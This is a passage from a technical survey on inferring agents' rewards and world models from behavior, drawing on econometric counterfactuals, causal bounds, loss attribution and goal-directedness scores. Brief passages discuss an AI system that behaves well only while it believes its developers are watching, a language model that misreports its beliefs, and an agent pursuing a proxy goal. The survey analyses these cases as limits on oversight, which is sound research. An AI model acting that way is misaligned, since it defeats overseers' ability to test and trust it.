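The theorem holds only if rewards can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the observer has to account only for potential shaping. That would be a strange assumption for the truck driver, who presumably dislikes floods and not just the decision to take the road. A limit on the size of the rewards is easier to justify. If the rewards for both outcomes are known to be between −10 and 10, the average after the change must be between 0.4 and 3.6, which makes the average reward a bounded property.

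### When all the remaining rewards agree

Even if the observer can't identify the reward, every reward that fits may predict the same policy in a particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove exactly when this happens for entropy planners whose reward depends only on the state and the action. Let K₁₂ be the matrix from their rank test for two environments, and let K₁₂₃ be the larger matrix that tests these two and the new one together. By their Theorem 11, all the rewards that fit the first two policies give the same policy in the third environment if and only if

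rank K₁₂₃ = rank K₁₂ + |S|.

This condition means that watching the agent in the third environment wouldn't rule out any more rewards. If the condition fails, at least one of the remaining rewards leads to a suboptimal policy there.

One test of this used a grid with 400 states, where wind pushes the agent one step in a random direction. The wind is exogenous, so no number of environments can identify the reward. But after four environments with different wind probabilities, more environments gave no further information, and the inferred reward produced the right policy for a new wind distribution. In the investment model, observations at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict behavior at 0.6.

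Rolland and colleagues also find that observing an agent's behavior at two discount rates in one environment is enough to predict its behavior at any third rate if the transition matrix of some action commutes with those of all the others. This means that when the agent takes this action and any other in succession, their order doesn't affect the probabilities of where it ends up.

### The same question in economics

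Economists often need to predict what people would do under a policy that nobody has tried. Such a prediction is called a counterfactual. Denmark, for example, has long had very high taxes on new cars, so there is little data on how people respond to low ones. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred drivers' preferences from their behavior under the high taxes and used those preferences to predict the effects of other tax rates.

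The standard tool is dynamic discrete choice. Each person in the model plans perfectly, but part of their payoff is random and visible only to them, so their choices look noisy to the observer. Under the usual assumption about these random payoffs, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the entropy planner.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, found out which counterfactuals an observer can predict without knowing the payoffs. Let Rₐ be the list of action a's payoffs in all states, let Tₐ be its transition matrix, and choose any action J as a reference. Then

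Rₐ = MₐR_J + bₐ, with Mₐ = (I − γTₐ)(I − γT_J)⁻¹.

To derive this relation, let V be the list of soft values and set the noise parameter β to 1. For the entropy planner, log πₐ = Rₐ + γTₐV − V, so Rₐ = (I − γTₐ)V + log πₐ. Solving this equation for V with action J and substituting the result into the equation for a gives the relation, with bₐ = log πₐ − Mₐ log π_J. The observer can calculate Mₐ and bₐ from the transitions, the discount rate and the choice probabilities. The payoffs of J can take any values, and once they are set, they determine the payoffs of every other action.

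For the robot, with charging as the reference action, the relation gives

R(low, work) = 0.1·R(low, charge) + 0.9·R(full, charge) + 0.2,

R(full, work) = −0.9·R(low, charge) + 1.9·R(full, charge) + 1.

If the reward for charging is 0, the reward for working is 0.2 with a low battery and 1 with a full one, as in the original reward function. If the reward for charging is 9 with a low battery and −1 with a full one, the reward for working is 0.2 and −9 respectively, as in the shaped reward function with a potential of 10 for a full battery.

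Now suppose a change turns each list of payoffs Rₐ into HₐRₐ + gₐ, where the observer knows the matrix Hₐ and the list gₐ. The change may also affect the transitions, which gives new matrices M̃ₐ. The new payoffs must satisfy the same kind of relation as the old ones. Substituting the old relation into the new one leaves a single term that contains the unknown payoffs, (HₐMₐ − M̃ₐH_J)R_J. The observer can therefore predict the new behavior if and only if

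HₐMₐ = M̃ₐH_J for every action a.

The table shows what this condition implies for the most common changes.

| Change | Can the observer predict the new behavior? |
|---|---|
| Add amounts fixed in advance to any of the payoffs | Always |
| Multiply all payoffs by the same positive number | Always |
| Remove an action and leave the states and other transitions alone | Always |
| Change some payoffs by a percentage | Only if all actions in a state get the same percentage and the transitions have a special form |
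| Give one group of people the payoffs of another | Not for only some of the actions; for all actions, only if both groups have the same Mₐ |
| Add an action | Only if its payoffs and transitions are suitable combinations of the existing ones |
| Change the transitions or the discount rate | Only if every Mₐ stays the same |

We already know that a noisy policy determines the difference in value between any two policies, and the first three answers fit this. A fixed bonus adds a known amount to each policy's value, and removing an action only removes some policies from the comparison. But a percentage increase adds an amount that depends on the unknown payoffs.

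Two changes to the robot's rewards show the difference. If we add 0.5 to the reward for working on a low battery, a perfect planner works at either battery level under both the original and the shaped reward functions. If we instead double the reward for working on a full battery, it rises from 1 to 2 under the original function, and the robot keeps its policy. Under the shaped function, it falls from −9 to −18, and the robot reverses its policy, working on a low battery and charging a full one.

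Kalouptsidi and colleagues also reexamined one of the best-known studies in the field. In 1987, Rust modeled when a bus company replaces its engines and predicted how often it would do so at other replacement costs. He assumed that the cost of replacing an engine doesn't depend on the bus's mileage. Without this kind of assumption, the company's observed behavior doesn't determine how often it would replace engines if replacement costs rose by a given percentage.

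Assumptions can also make more changes predictable. Many studies assume that the payoff is a known function of market conditions, multiplied by an unknown coefficient, plus an unknown cost that doesn't depend on those conditions. If this is correct and market conditions vary enough, behavior determines the coefficient but not the cost. The observer can then predict the effects of a change in the market's transition probabilities, even though such a change usually fails the test.

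### A firm and its entry subsidy

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate these results with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market where demand may be high, medium or low. The firm pays 9 to enter and a fixed cost of 5.5 in each later period it stays active, and it receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. Its discount rate is 0.95.

Researchers studying real firms rarely have data on all these costs, so they usually assume that either the scrap value or the fixed cost is zero. If we set the scrap value to zero, we get an entry cost of −0.5. If we set the fixed cost to zero, we get an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120. Both versions fit the firm's behavior perfectly. They differ from the truth by potential shaping, with potentials of 10 and −110, respectively, for having been active in the previous period.

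Now the government subsidizes entry, either by paying 0.9 or by paying 10 percent of the cost. The two subsidies are identical for the real firm. The table gives the firm's chance of being active under each.

| Situation and subsidy | No subsidy | True costs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering at low demand, 0.9 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entering at low demand, 10 percent | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
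| Staying at medium demand, 0.9 | 80.9% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Staying at medium demand, 10 percent | 80.9% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |

All three versions give the same result for the fixed payment. Their results for the percentage subsidy differ because the first false version has a negative entry cost, which turns the subsidy into a small tax, and the second has such a high entry cost that the subsidy is worth 11.35. A subsidy that large makes it profitable to enter and leave the market repeatedly.

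All three versions also predict that an inactive firm enters 87 percent of the time if the three levels of demand become equally likely in every period. The predictions match because the potentials depend only on whether the firm was active in the previous period, and the change in demand doesn't affect how that state evolves.

Predicting how much a change benefits the firm is harder than predicting what the firm does. If we double all the payoffs, for example, we can predict the firm's new behavior, but its gain depends on the original value, which isn't an invariant. For a fixed payment, the observer can determine both the behavior and the gain. The payment of 0.9 is worth 5.5 to an inactive firm at low demand in all three versions. The 10 percent subsidy is also worth 5.5 under the true costs, but −0.3 and 89.8 under the two false versions.

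### Farmland in the United States

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also studied real decisions about whether to plant crops, using data from 515 US counties for 2010 to 2013 and a smaller group of counties from 2008. An earlier study by Scott had assumed that the unknown part of the payoff from not planting is zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared Scott's method with one that doesn't need this assumption because it uses the resale price of land as a measure of its value to the owner. A statistical test rejected the assumption.

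The two methods give very different costs for planting crops. With Scott's assumption, planting costs an average of \$722 per acre if the field had crops the year before and \$2,584 if it had been out of crops for a year. With resale prices, the costs are \$1,229 and \$1,119. The second pair seems more plausible, because a year of rest often makes a field easier to replant. But it relies on another assumption, that a field's price equals its value to a typical owner.

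Both methods predict that a lasting 10 percent increase in crop returns would expand cropland by a little under 6 percent in the long run, an elasticity of 0.57. The assumption makes no difference here because the increase affects only the part of the payoff that can be inferred from behavior.

The methods give opposite predictions for a tax on fertilizer. Farmers who rest a field need less fertilizer afterward, so the researchers modeled the tax as an added cost of replanting without a rest, equal to 10 percent of the benefit of a year's rest. With Scott's assumption, the model predicts that cropland will grow by 32 percent. With resale prices, it predicts a decrease about half as large. The predicted growth occurs because, under Scott's assumption, resting a field appears to make planting more expensive, so the benefit is negative and the tax acts as a subsidy.

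### Bounds and the state of the field

When the remaining rewards disagree about a prediction, the prediction may still be a bounded property. In 2020, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura, Lima and Souza-Rodrigues developed methods for finding the range of predictions that fit the data while allowing for sampling error.

In every version that fits, the 10 percent subsidy is a fixed payment of one tenth of the entry cost. The observer can predict the firm's response to any fixed payment, but doesn't know the size of this one. If the scrap value and the fixed cost can't be negative, the entry cost must be between −0.5 and 113.5, and the firm's chance of entering at low demand between 72.5 and 99.8 percent. If the observer also learns that the entry cost is between 0 and 9, the range narrows to 73.0 to 80.3 percent. The observer then knows that the subsidy won't discourage entry, even without knowing the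 exact costs.

Rawat and Rust conclude in their August 2026 survey that nobody can recover a unique reward and unique beliefs from behavior without strong prior assumptions, which are hard to verify. They warn that a self-driving car whose reward was inferred from city traffic may fail on rural roads if its designers did not separate the drivers' preferences from the way city traffic moves. They also cite Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, who found that passing a rank test doesn't guarantee successful transfer when data is limited. The transfer error also depends on how different the training environments are.

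Rawat and Rust also cite studies in which a model estimated from the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group behaved. Sometimes a fact about the situation provides the missing assumption. For example, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied people who read fiction in installments. They assumed that a reader who quits gets a payoff of zero from then on, which let them separate enjoyment of the current episode from the hope of enjoying later ones.

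Nearly all of these methods assume people know the true transition probabilities. This includes "model-free" methods, which learn from recorded transitions without estimating the probabilities. Rawat and Rust doubt that the assumption is generally true. They cite a study that attributes professional tennis players' poor choices of serve to false beliefs about which serves win points. An observer who assumed these players had accurate beliefs could conclude that they wanted something other than to win.

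## Predicting behavior in new situations when the world model is unknown

An observer who knows how an environment works can predict some of an agent's responses to a change without knowing the agent's reward. Now suppose the observer knows the agent's reward but not its model of the environment. For example, a hospital's AI system chooses between two treatments with the goal of curing as many patients as possible. The system's developers have plenty of data on its choices and their results. The hospital then starts giving every patient a second drug, which changes their blood pressure, and includes this in the system's input. The developers want to predict which treatment the system will choose now.

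Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much an observer can predict in cases like this. If an agent performs well under many changes or at many goals, its behavior reveals how its environment works. But the developers have seen this system in only one environment, where many world models would lead to the same behavior. Bellot and colleagues therefore ask which decisions would be wrong under all of these models.

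### Grounded agents

They describe both the environment and the agent's beliefs with structural causal models. Each observed variable in such a model is a function of other variables, some of which may be hidden, with no circular dependence. In the hospital, blood pressure might depend on a patient's fitness, which nobody measures, and recovery might depend on fitness, blood pressure and the treatment. An intervention fixes one variable at a set value, replacing its function, and leaves the other functions unchanged. The second drug does this to blood pressure.

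Patients who naturally have a certain blood pressure may therefore differ from patients who reach it with a drug. Fit patients may have good blood pressure and also recover easily, but giving patients a drug that improves their blood pressure doesn't make them fitter.

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model and always chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They make no claim about how the agent works internally. The utility Y is between 0 and 1. In the hospital, it is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

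An agent is grounded in an environment if it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions there, meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for all the observed variables under every decision. A grounded agent can still be wrong about the hidden causes behind those probabilities. The planner and the utility are known, so the rationalization set contains one explanation for each causal model grounded in the training environment.

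An agent is weakly predictable after a change if at least one decision is optimal under none of these models. It is strongly predictable if the same decision is the only optimal one under all of them. The definitions are equivalent when there are only two decisions.

If the observer knew how the agent would rank every possible intervention, they could recover the agent's causal model. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) attributes a theorem of this kind to Halpern and Piermont. The survey also cites Ellis and Thysen's warning that agents usually control only a few of the variables that affect them, as with the hospital's system, which controls only the treatment.

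### The effect of fixing one variable

Let Z be a patient's blood pressure, and suppose the second drug fixes it at the value z. Let P₁(z, Y=1) be the share of patients in training who naturally have Z = z and recover with treatment 1, and define the other shares in the same way.

The drug changes nothing for patients who would have had Z = z anyway, so a grounded agent must have correct beliefs about how they respond. The observer has never seen the other patients with Z = z, so the agent might believe that all of them will now recover, or that none will. In the agent's model, the recovery rate under treatment d after the intervention is therefore between

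P_d(z, Y=1) and P_d(z, Y=1) + 1 − P_d(z) = 1 − P_d(z, Y=0).

The agent's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is the difference between their recovery rates. It is smallest when treatment 1 has its lowest possible rate and treatment 0 has its highest:

preference for 1 over 0 ≥ P₁(z, Y=1) + P₀(z, Y=0) − 1.

No better bound is possible, because the preference equals the bound in one grounded model. In that model, every patient whose blood pressure changes recovers with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1.

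The main example of Bellot and colleagues has five equally common types of patient and a drug that sets Z to 1. The developers can't see a patient's type. The table shows whether each type recovers in training and in two models of what happens after the intervention. Each cell lists the result for treatment 0, followed by the result for treatment 1.

| Type | Natural Z | Training | Model A, Z fixed at 1 | Model B, Z fixed at 1 |
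|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Recovery rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models are grounded, because they agree about everything that happens in training. But after the intervention, an agent with model A would choose treatment 1 and an agent with model B would choose treatment 0.

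For these patients, P₁(z, Y=1) is 0.4 and P₀(z, Y=0) is 0.2, so the preference for treatment 1 is at least −0.4. Swapping the treatments gives 0.2 + 0 − 1, so the preference for treatment 0 is at least −0.8. Both bounds are negative, so the developers can't rule out either treatment.

This may be surprising, because treatment 1 cured every patient in training who had Z = 1, while treatment 0 cured half of them. But these patients were only 40 percent of the total, and the others may respond differently.

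### When the observer can rule out a decision

Now suppose that 90 percent of patients naturally have Z = z, whichever treatment they get. Among them, treatment 1 succeeds 90 percent of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 40 percent of the time. Then P₁(z, Y=1) is 0.81 and P₀(z, Y=0) is 0.54, so the preference for treatment 1 is at least 0.81 + 0.54 − 1 = 0.35. Every grounded agent that maximizes recovery will therefore choose treatment 1, which makes the choice an invariant. The strength of the preference is a bounded property, between 0.35 and 0.55.

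A third treatment shows the difference between weak and strong predictability.

| Treatment | Success when Z = z in training | Lowest rate after the intervention | Highest rate after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 36% | 46% |
| 1 | 90% | 81% | 91% |
| 2 | 85% | 76.5% | 86.5% |

The observer can still rule out treatment 0, so the agent is weakly predictable. But the ranges for treatments 1 and 2 overlap, so the agent isn't strongly predictable. It would be strongly predictable if the lowest rate for one treatment were above the highest rates for both of the others.

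The range of possible values for the preference between two decisions has width 2 − P₁(z) − P₀(z). If z occurs with probability p under both decisions, the width is 2(1 − p). When z occurs 1 percent of the time, the width is 1.98, close to the maximum of 2 for a range from −1 to 1. If two treatments' success rates differ by 50 percentage points when Z = z, the observer can rule out the worse one only if p is above two thirds. If p is one half or less, the observer can't rule out either one, even if one always succeeds and the other always fails when Z = z. Behavioral data is therefore least useful for predicting how an agent will respond to conditions that were rare in training, which may be the conditions that matter most for safety.

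The agent may also base its decision on other facts about the patient. If it sees a context c, such as a fast heart rate, then the lowest possible success rate for decision d is

P_d(c, z, Y=1) / (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)).

The denominator allows for the possibility that every patient whose blood pressure changes will also have a fast heart rate. In the example with the bound of 0.35, suppose half the patients with Z = z have a fast heart rate, and the treatments work as well for them as for the others. The bound for patients with a fast heart rate is then 0.23. If only a tenth have a fast heart rate, the bound is −0.29, and the observer can't rule out treatment 0 for them.

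### Unknown changes and additional data

So far the agent has known exactly how the environment would change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only that something will affect blood pressure, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever happened in training. For example, the agent might believe that the change will give every patient the opposite blood pressure. The training data shows how each patient responds at their own blood pressure but not at the other one. The agent could therefore believe that treatment 1 will now cure everyone and treatment 0 will cure nobody, or the reverse.

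The observer can conclude more if both they and the agent know how common each blood pressure will be. Suppose the hospital with five types of patient starts treating an older population, where 90 percent have Z = 1 instead of 40 percent. For patients with Z = 1, Bellot and colleagues' formula bounds the preference for treatment 1 at about −0.56 and the preference for treatment 0 at −1. They note that the formula doesn't always give the best possible bound. Counting the types of patient directly improves the second bound to −0.89, but the developers still can't rule out either treatment.

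Data from other environments can also help. Suppose the hospital plans to fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 45 percent of patients in training naturally had both new values, so the developers can't rule out either treatment from the training data. But they may also have data from a trial that fixed diet alone, in which 90 percent of patients naturally had the new blood pressure. If the agent is grounded in the trial too, and the treatments succeeded 90 and 40 percent of the time for those patients, the bound is 0.35 again. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bound from such a trial is at least as good as the bound from the original environment.

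With several environments, the condition uses the best bound that any one or two of them provide. It is presented as exact but proved only for two environments, and an observer with three can sometimes do better. Suppose half of all patients naturally have the new blood pressure and half naturally have the new diet, independently of each other. In a trial that fixed diet, treatment 1 cured everyone who already had the new blood pressure. In a trial that fixed blood pressure, it cured everyone who already had the new diet. Each trial shows that treatment 1 will cure at least half the patients when the hospital fixes both. All the data together raises that bound to three quarters, because three quarters of patients naturally have at least one of the new values.

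Knowledge of the causal structure can help even more. Suppose the agent knows that nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery. Then patients who get a certain blood pressure from a drug respond like those who have it naturally. In the example with five types of patient, treatment 1 would cure everyone after the intervention and treatment 0 would cure half, so the agent would choose treatment 1.

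A weaker assumption is that patients of the same age group respond alike. Suppose that among patients with Z = z, the success rate of treatment 1 is higher than that of treatment 0 by 50 percentage points for the young and 20 for the old. Then the agent's preference for treatment 1 is between 0.2 and 0.5, however rare z was in training. But the observer has to assume that the causal structure is right and that the agent believes it.

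### Perceived unfairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an observer can tell if an agent believes its decisions are unfair or harmful. They use a common definition of fairness, under which a decision is fair to people in one group if the result would have been the same had they belonged to another group.

Suppose an agent admits people to a training course, and its utility is 1 if a person completes the course. In training, 70 percent of the women it admits complete the course. The fairness gap for these women is the completion rate they would have had as men, according to the agent's model, minus their actual rate. Nobody has observed these women as men, so the first rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and the gap anything from −0.7 to 0.3.

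The gap can always be zero, so the observer can never conclude that the agent believes a decision is unfair. The range also always has width 1, so the observer can never conclude that the agent believes it is even approximately fair.

An alternative definition compares the results of changing a person's group while keeping everything else about them the same. Bellot and colleagues find bounds on this gap that depend more on the data, but these bounds also always include zero. This is because no person in the data belongs to both groups, so the shares of people who provide evidence about each group add up to at most 1.

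Bellot and colleagues say a decision harms a person if the person would have been better off with some default decision. The harm of treatment 1 is then the share of patients who would recover with the default but not with treatment 1. The paper's printed bounds for this share can't be right, because they give a harm of 1 when both treatments always succeed. Those bounds apply to the share of patients who would recover whichever treatment they received.

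Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived bounds for quantities of this kind. In the form that *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) gives, the results of experiments with both treatments imply that

max(0, P₀(Y=1) − P₁(Y=1)) ≤ harm ≤ min(P₀(Y=1), P₁(Y=0)),

where treatment 0 is the default. For example, if the default cures 60 percent of patients and treatment 1 cures 70 percent, then treatment 1 might harm nobody, or it might harm 30 percent of patients while helping another 40 percent. A grounded agent that maximizes recovery could believe either, so its behavior doesn't determine how much harm it thinks it causes.

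The lower bound on harm is above zero only if the default has a higher success rate than the chosen treatment. In training, a grounded agent that maximizes recovery never chooses a treatment with a lower success rate than the default, so its choices there can't prove that it believes it harms anyone. They can show that it believes the harm is small, because a treatment that succeeds 98 percent of the time can harm at most 2 percent of patients.

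### Testing the assumptions

Real agents may have slightly wrong beliefs even about their training environment. If the agent's probability for any event may be wrong by up to 0.1, each of the two probabilities in the bound can fall by 0.1, so the bound can fall by 0.2. In the example with five types of patient, the bounds become −0.6 and −0.9. (Bellot and colleagues give −0.55 and −0.88 because they searched a random sample of possible beliefs and missed the most extreme ones.) The bound of 0.35 falls to 0.15, so the observer can still rule out treatment 0.

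An agent may also fail to notice small differences between its options. If it reliably chooses the better option only when the difference in expected utility exceeds some threshold λ, the observer can rule out a decision only when the bound exceeds λ. With a bound of 0.15 and a threshold of 0.1, the prediction still holds.

Larger failures of optimization are a more serious problem. Bellot and colleagues point out that developers might train an agent never to take actions that people consider harmful, whatever their expected utility. If treatment 1 were such an action, the agent would choose treatment 0 despite the bound. An observer who knows nothing about the planner can't predict anything from past behavior.

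*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test of approximate rationality for language models that compares a model's actions with its stated beliefs. Suppose a model states that patients in two groups all have a 30 percent chance of being ill, but it treats only one group, and that group turns out to be ill more often. The model's actions then contain information about illness that its stated probabilities don't. An approximately rational agent that held the stated beliefs could not act this way, whatever its utility. A model that fails the test may be irrational or may misreport its beliefs, so an observer can't rely on both its rationality and its statements.

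The assumption that the observer can measure the agent's utility may be the hardest to justify. An agent may have learned to pursue a proxy that usually accompanied high utility in training. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to utility, they can't rule out any decision.

Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that counts a recovered patient as healthy with probability at least α. Their bound on the agent's preference for treatment 1 is then α·P₁(z, Y=1) − 1. When α is 0.9, the bounds in the example with five types are −0.64 and −0.82. This bound can never be above zero, so it can never rule out a decision, even when α is 1. An agent that counted every patient as healthy would meet the condition perfectly and have no preference between treatments.

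A stronger assumption would fix this. If the proxy differs from recovery for at most 5 percent of patients under each treatment, the bound falls by at most 0.1, which in the earlier example takes it from 0.35 to no lower than 0.25. The observer then needs to know how often the two differ in training, but not how often they differ after the change.

However, the prediction also requires that nothing else changes. An agent might behave well in training because it believes its developers are watching, and behave differently once it believes they have stopped. If it never believed during training that they had stopped, the probability of z is zero and the bound is −1. Much of the worry about AI systems that behave well only during testing concerns cases like this, where the theorem implies that good behavior in tests alone can't rule anything out.

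### When the agent has never tried an action

To calculate these bounds, the observer has to know the results of every action, including those the agent usually rejects. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume that the agent sometimes tries each action in every situation, as it might early in training. If the agent has never tried some action, the observer may be unable to explain even the agent's past failures.

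Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, study agents that use a learned world model to plan. When such an agent does badly, either the world model or the planner may be at fault. They define each part of the loss by asking what the same planner would do with a perfectly accurate model. The loss that would remain is due to the planner, and the rest is due to the model. (The model's part can be negative, because a false model sometimes leads a bad planner to a better action.)

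Their Theorem 1 is that watching the agent may not reveal how to divide the loss. In the proof, the agent chooses once among three actions, A, B and C, and gets a reward of, say, 10 if the action works. A never works and C always works. The world model wrongly predicts that no action works. The planner considers only A and B and chooses the one with the higher predicted reward, or A if they are tied. The agent therefore always takes A and gets nothing, which is a loss of 10. How much of this loss is due to the model depends on how often B would have worked.

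| Chance that B works | Average reward with an accurate model | Loss due to the model | Loss due to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The agent never tries B, so its behavior and rewards are the same in all four cases, however long the observer watches. The safest guess, that the planner accounts for 5 of the 10, could be off by 5. Zhu and colleagues prove that every method of estimating this number has an average error of at least 5 in one of these worlds.

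The theorem fixes the planner, the world model and the rewards, all of which the observer knows, and varies only the true chance that B works. So even an observer who knew exactly what the agent believed and how it made decisions couldn't divide the loss. The agent's model is also completely accurate about A, the only action it ever takes, so checking its predictions against its experience wouldn't reveal any error. But the theorem shows only that such cases exist, not that every failure is ambiguous.

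Zhu and colleagues also describe a variant in which the observer knows the true environment and the world model but not the planner. With the false model, every planner chooses a worthless action. With an accurate model, some planners would choose the good action every time, some only part of the time, and others never. This variant is closer to the problem of explaining a known policy, because several planners fit the same behavior and differ only in what they would do with an accurate model.

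Experiments can resolve the ambiguity. In the first example, the observer could try B repeatedly and record how often it works. More generally, the observer could give the planner an accurate model and compare the resulting policy with both the original policy and the best policy. With 1,000 runs of each policy, the observer can estimate both parts of the loss to within about 10 percent of the highest possible return, with 95 percent confidence.

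Zhu and colleagues tested this on 400 pairs of environments that produced identical records and differed only in one untried action. Their method attributed the loss correctly 50.25 percent of the time from the records alone, which is about chance, and 100 percent of the time with targeted tests of the untried action.

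## Goal-directedness scores and claims that hold for most utilities

When an observer doesn't know an agent's planner, beliefs or utility, the explanations that fit its policy may have little in common. Researchers can still compute a single number from the whole set, or show that some property holds for most utilities, even if not for all.

A number computed from the whole set is always an invariant. Let s(π, U) measure how well utility U explains policy π, and fix a class of utilities. Then the score

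S(π) = max over U in the class of s(π, U)

depends only on the policy and the class. The agent's true utility doesn't appear in the formula, so observers who disagree about that utility still have to agree about the score. The same is true of an average with fixed weights. In the example with four options, d could rank first, second or third, but the highest rank that fits the agent's choices is first, whichever ranking is true.

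But anything an observer can compute from the policy is an invariant, so the score is useful only if it measures something interesting. Whether it does depends heavily on the class.

### How well a goal predicts behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

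To find out what behavior a utility U predicts, they take each level of expected utility that some policy can reach and find the most random policy at that level. This covers incompetent agents as well as perfect ones. In an MDP, the resulting policies are those of the entropy planner, one for each value of β, including negative values. MEG measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does:

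MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log(1/|A|))],

where the sum is over the agent's decisions and the average is over the situations that π leads to.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves in one of those directions. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best β is about 0.69. The average log-probability of its moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that moves at random has a MEG of zero. MEG can also be read as a measure of evidence. After 20 runs, the first mouse's behavior typically favors the goal over random movement by about 47 to 1.

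The algorithm for a known utility adjusts β step by step. The slope of predictive accuracy with respect to β is the agent's expected utility minus the model's. The mouse's utility averages 0.6, while a model with β = 1 averages 0.76, so the algorithm lowers β until the model also averages 0.6. Predictive accuracy is a concave function of β, so the algorithm finds the global maximum.

Multiplying the utility by a nonzero number or adding a constant doesn't change MEG, because the most random policy at each level stays the same. Potential shaping also leaves it unchanged. If β were fixed at 1 instead, the score would depend on the unit of utility. Doubling the utility would raise the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018 for the mouse that always gets the cheese, and lower it from −0.53 to −0.82 for the other mouse.

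The multiplier can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from cheese gets the maximum score for the goal of reaching it. MEG therefore can't distinguish a utility from its negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could fix this by making the score negative for policies that do worse than random.

### When the utility is unknown

If the observer doesn't know the utility, MEG is the highest score of any utility in a chosen class, such as all the utilities that depend on a certain variable. In this case, the algorithm adjusts both the utility and β. When a neural network represents the utility, the algorithm may get stuck before it finds the best one, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG.

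MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in a 4-by-10 grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. They enlarged the goal region to make the task easier and also tested policies that act at random some of the time.

| Policy | MEG for the task's reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal region of length 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
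| Optimal, length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.091 |

When the goal region is large, many policies do well, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. But the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its behavior better than the task's reward does. The utility with the highest score is therefore not the one the agent was optimizing. In the first row, the search probably missed the best utility, since the network should have been able to represent the task's reward and score at least 37.8.

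The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprisingly large for a policy that is still mostly optimal. This is probably because the policy, unlike the entropy planner, makes serious mistakes as often as minor ones. The score therefore depends on an assumption about the form of the noise.

MEG also can't distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a variable T only through other variables S, its score for S is at least as high as its score for T. An agent that works toward some state of the world next week will therefore score at least as high for the state of the world tomorrow as for the state next week.

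The choice of variables affects the score even more. If utilities can depend on the agent's own actions, then for every deterministic policy some utility rewards exactly what the policy does, so the policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text. If the observer leaves out the variable the agent is trying to influence, the score may be misleadingly low.

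### Agents and devices

A different approach is to average over explanations. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds. A device follows a rule from inputs to outputs, much like the indifferent planner. An agent has a utility and usually takes the best action for it. Each kind gets a prior probability of one half, which it divides among its members. If M_a and M_d are the average probabilities that agents and devices give to the observed behavior, Bayes' rule gives

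P(agent | behavior) = M_a / (M_a + M_d).

The experiment used a triangle that moves around a grid with four colored balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it, while an agent tries to reach one of the balloons. A lower number in the table means a better explanation.

| Behavior | −log M_d | −log M_a | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | hundreds of millions to 1 for a device |
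| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | about 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | about 12 to 1 for a device |

The probability depends on the prior as well as the behavior. An observer who initially gave agents a probability of only 1 percent would still conclude that the triangle in the second row is probably an agent, but at odds of less than 10 to 1.

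Whether the triangle counts as an agent also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, and −log M_d was 64.5. If agents can change goals, −log M_a is 30.3 and the triangle is almost certainly an agent. If they can't, −log M_a is 92.1 and the triangle is almost certainly a device.

The class of devices matters too. If it contained every program, weighted by simplicity, it would include programs that plan toward a goal. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device would then take at most a fixed number of extra bits, no matter how much the agent did. Their experiments can yield strong evidence for agency only because the devices are so simple.

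### Kosoy's score

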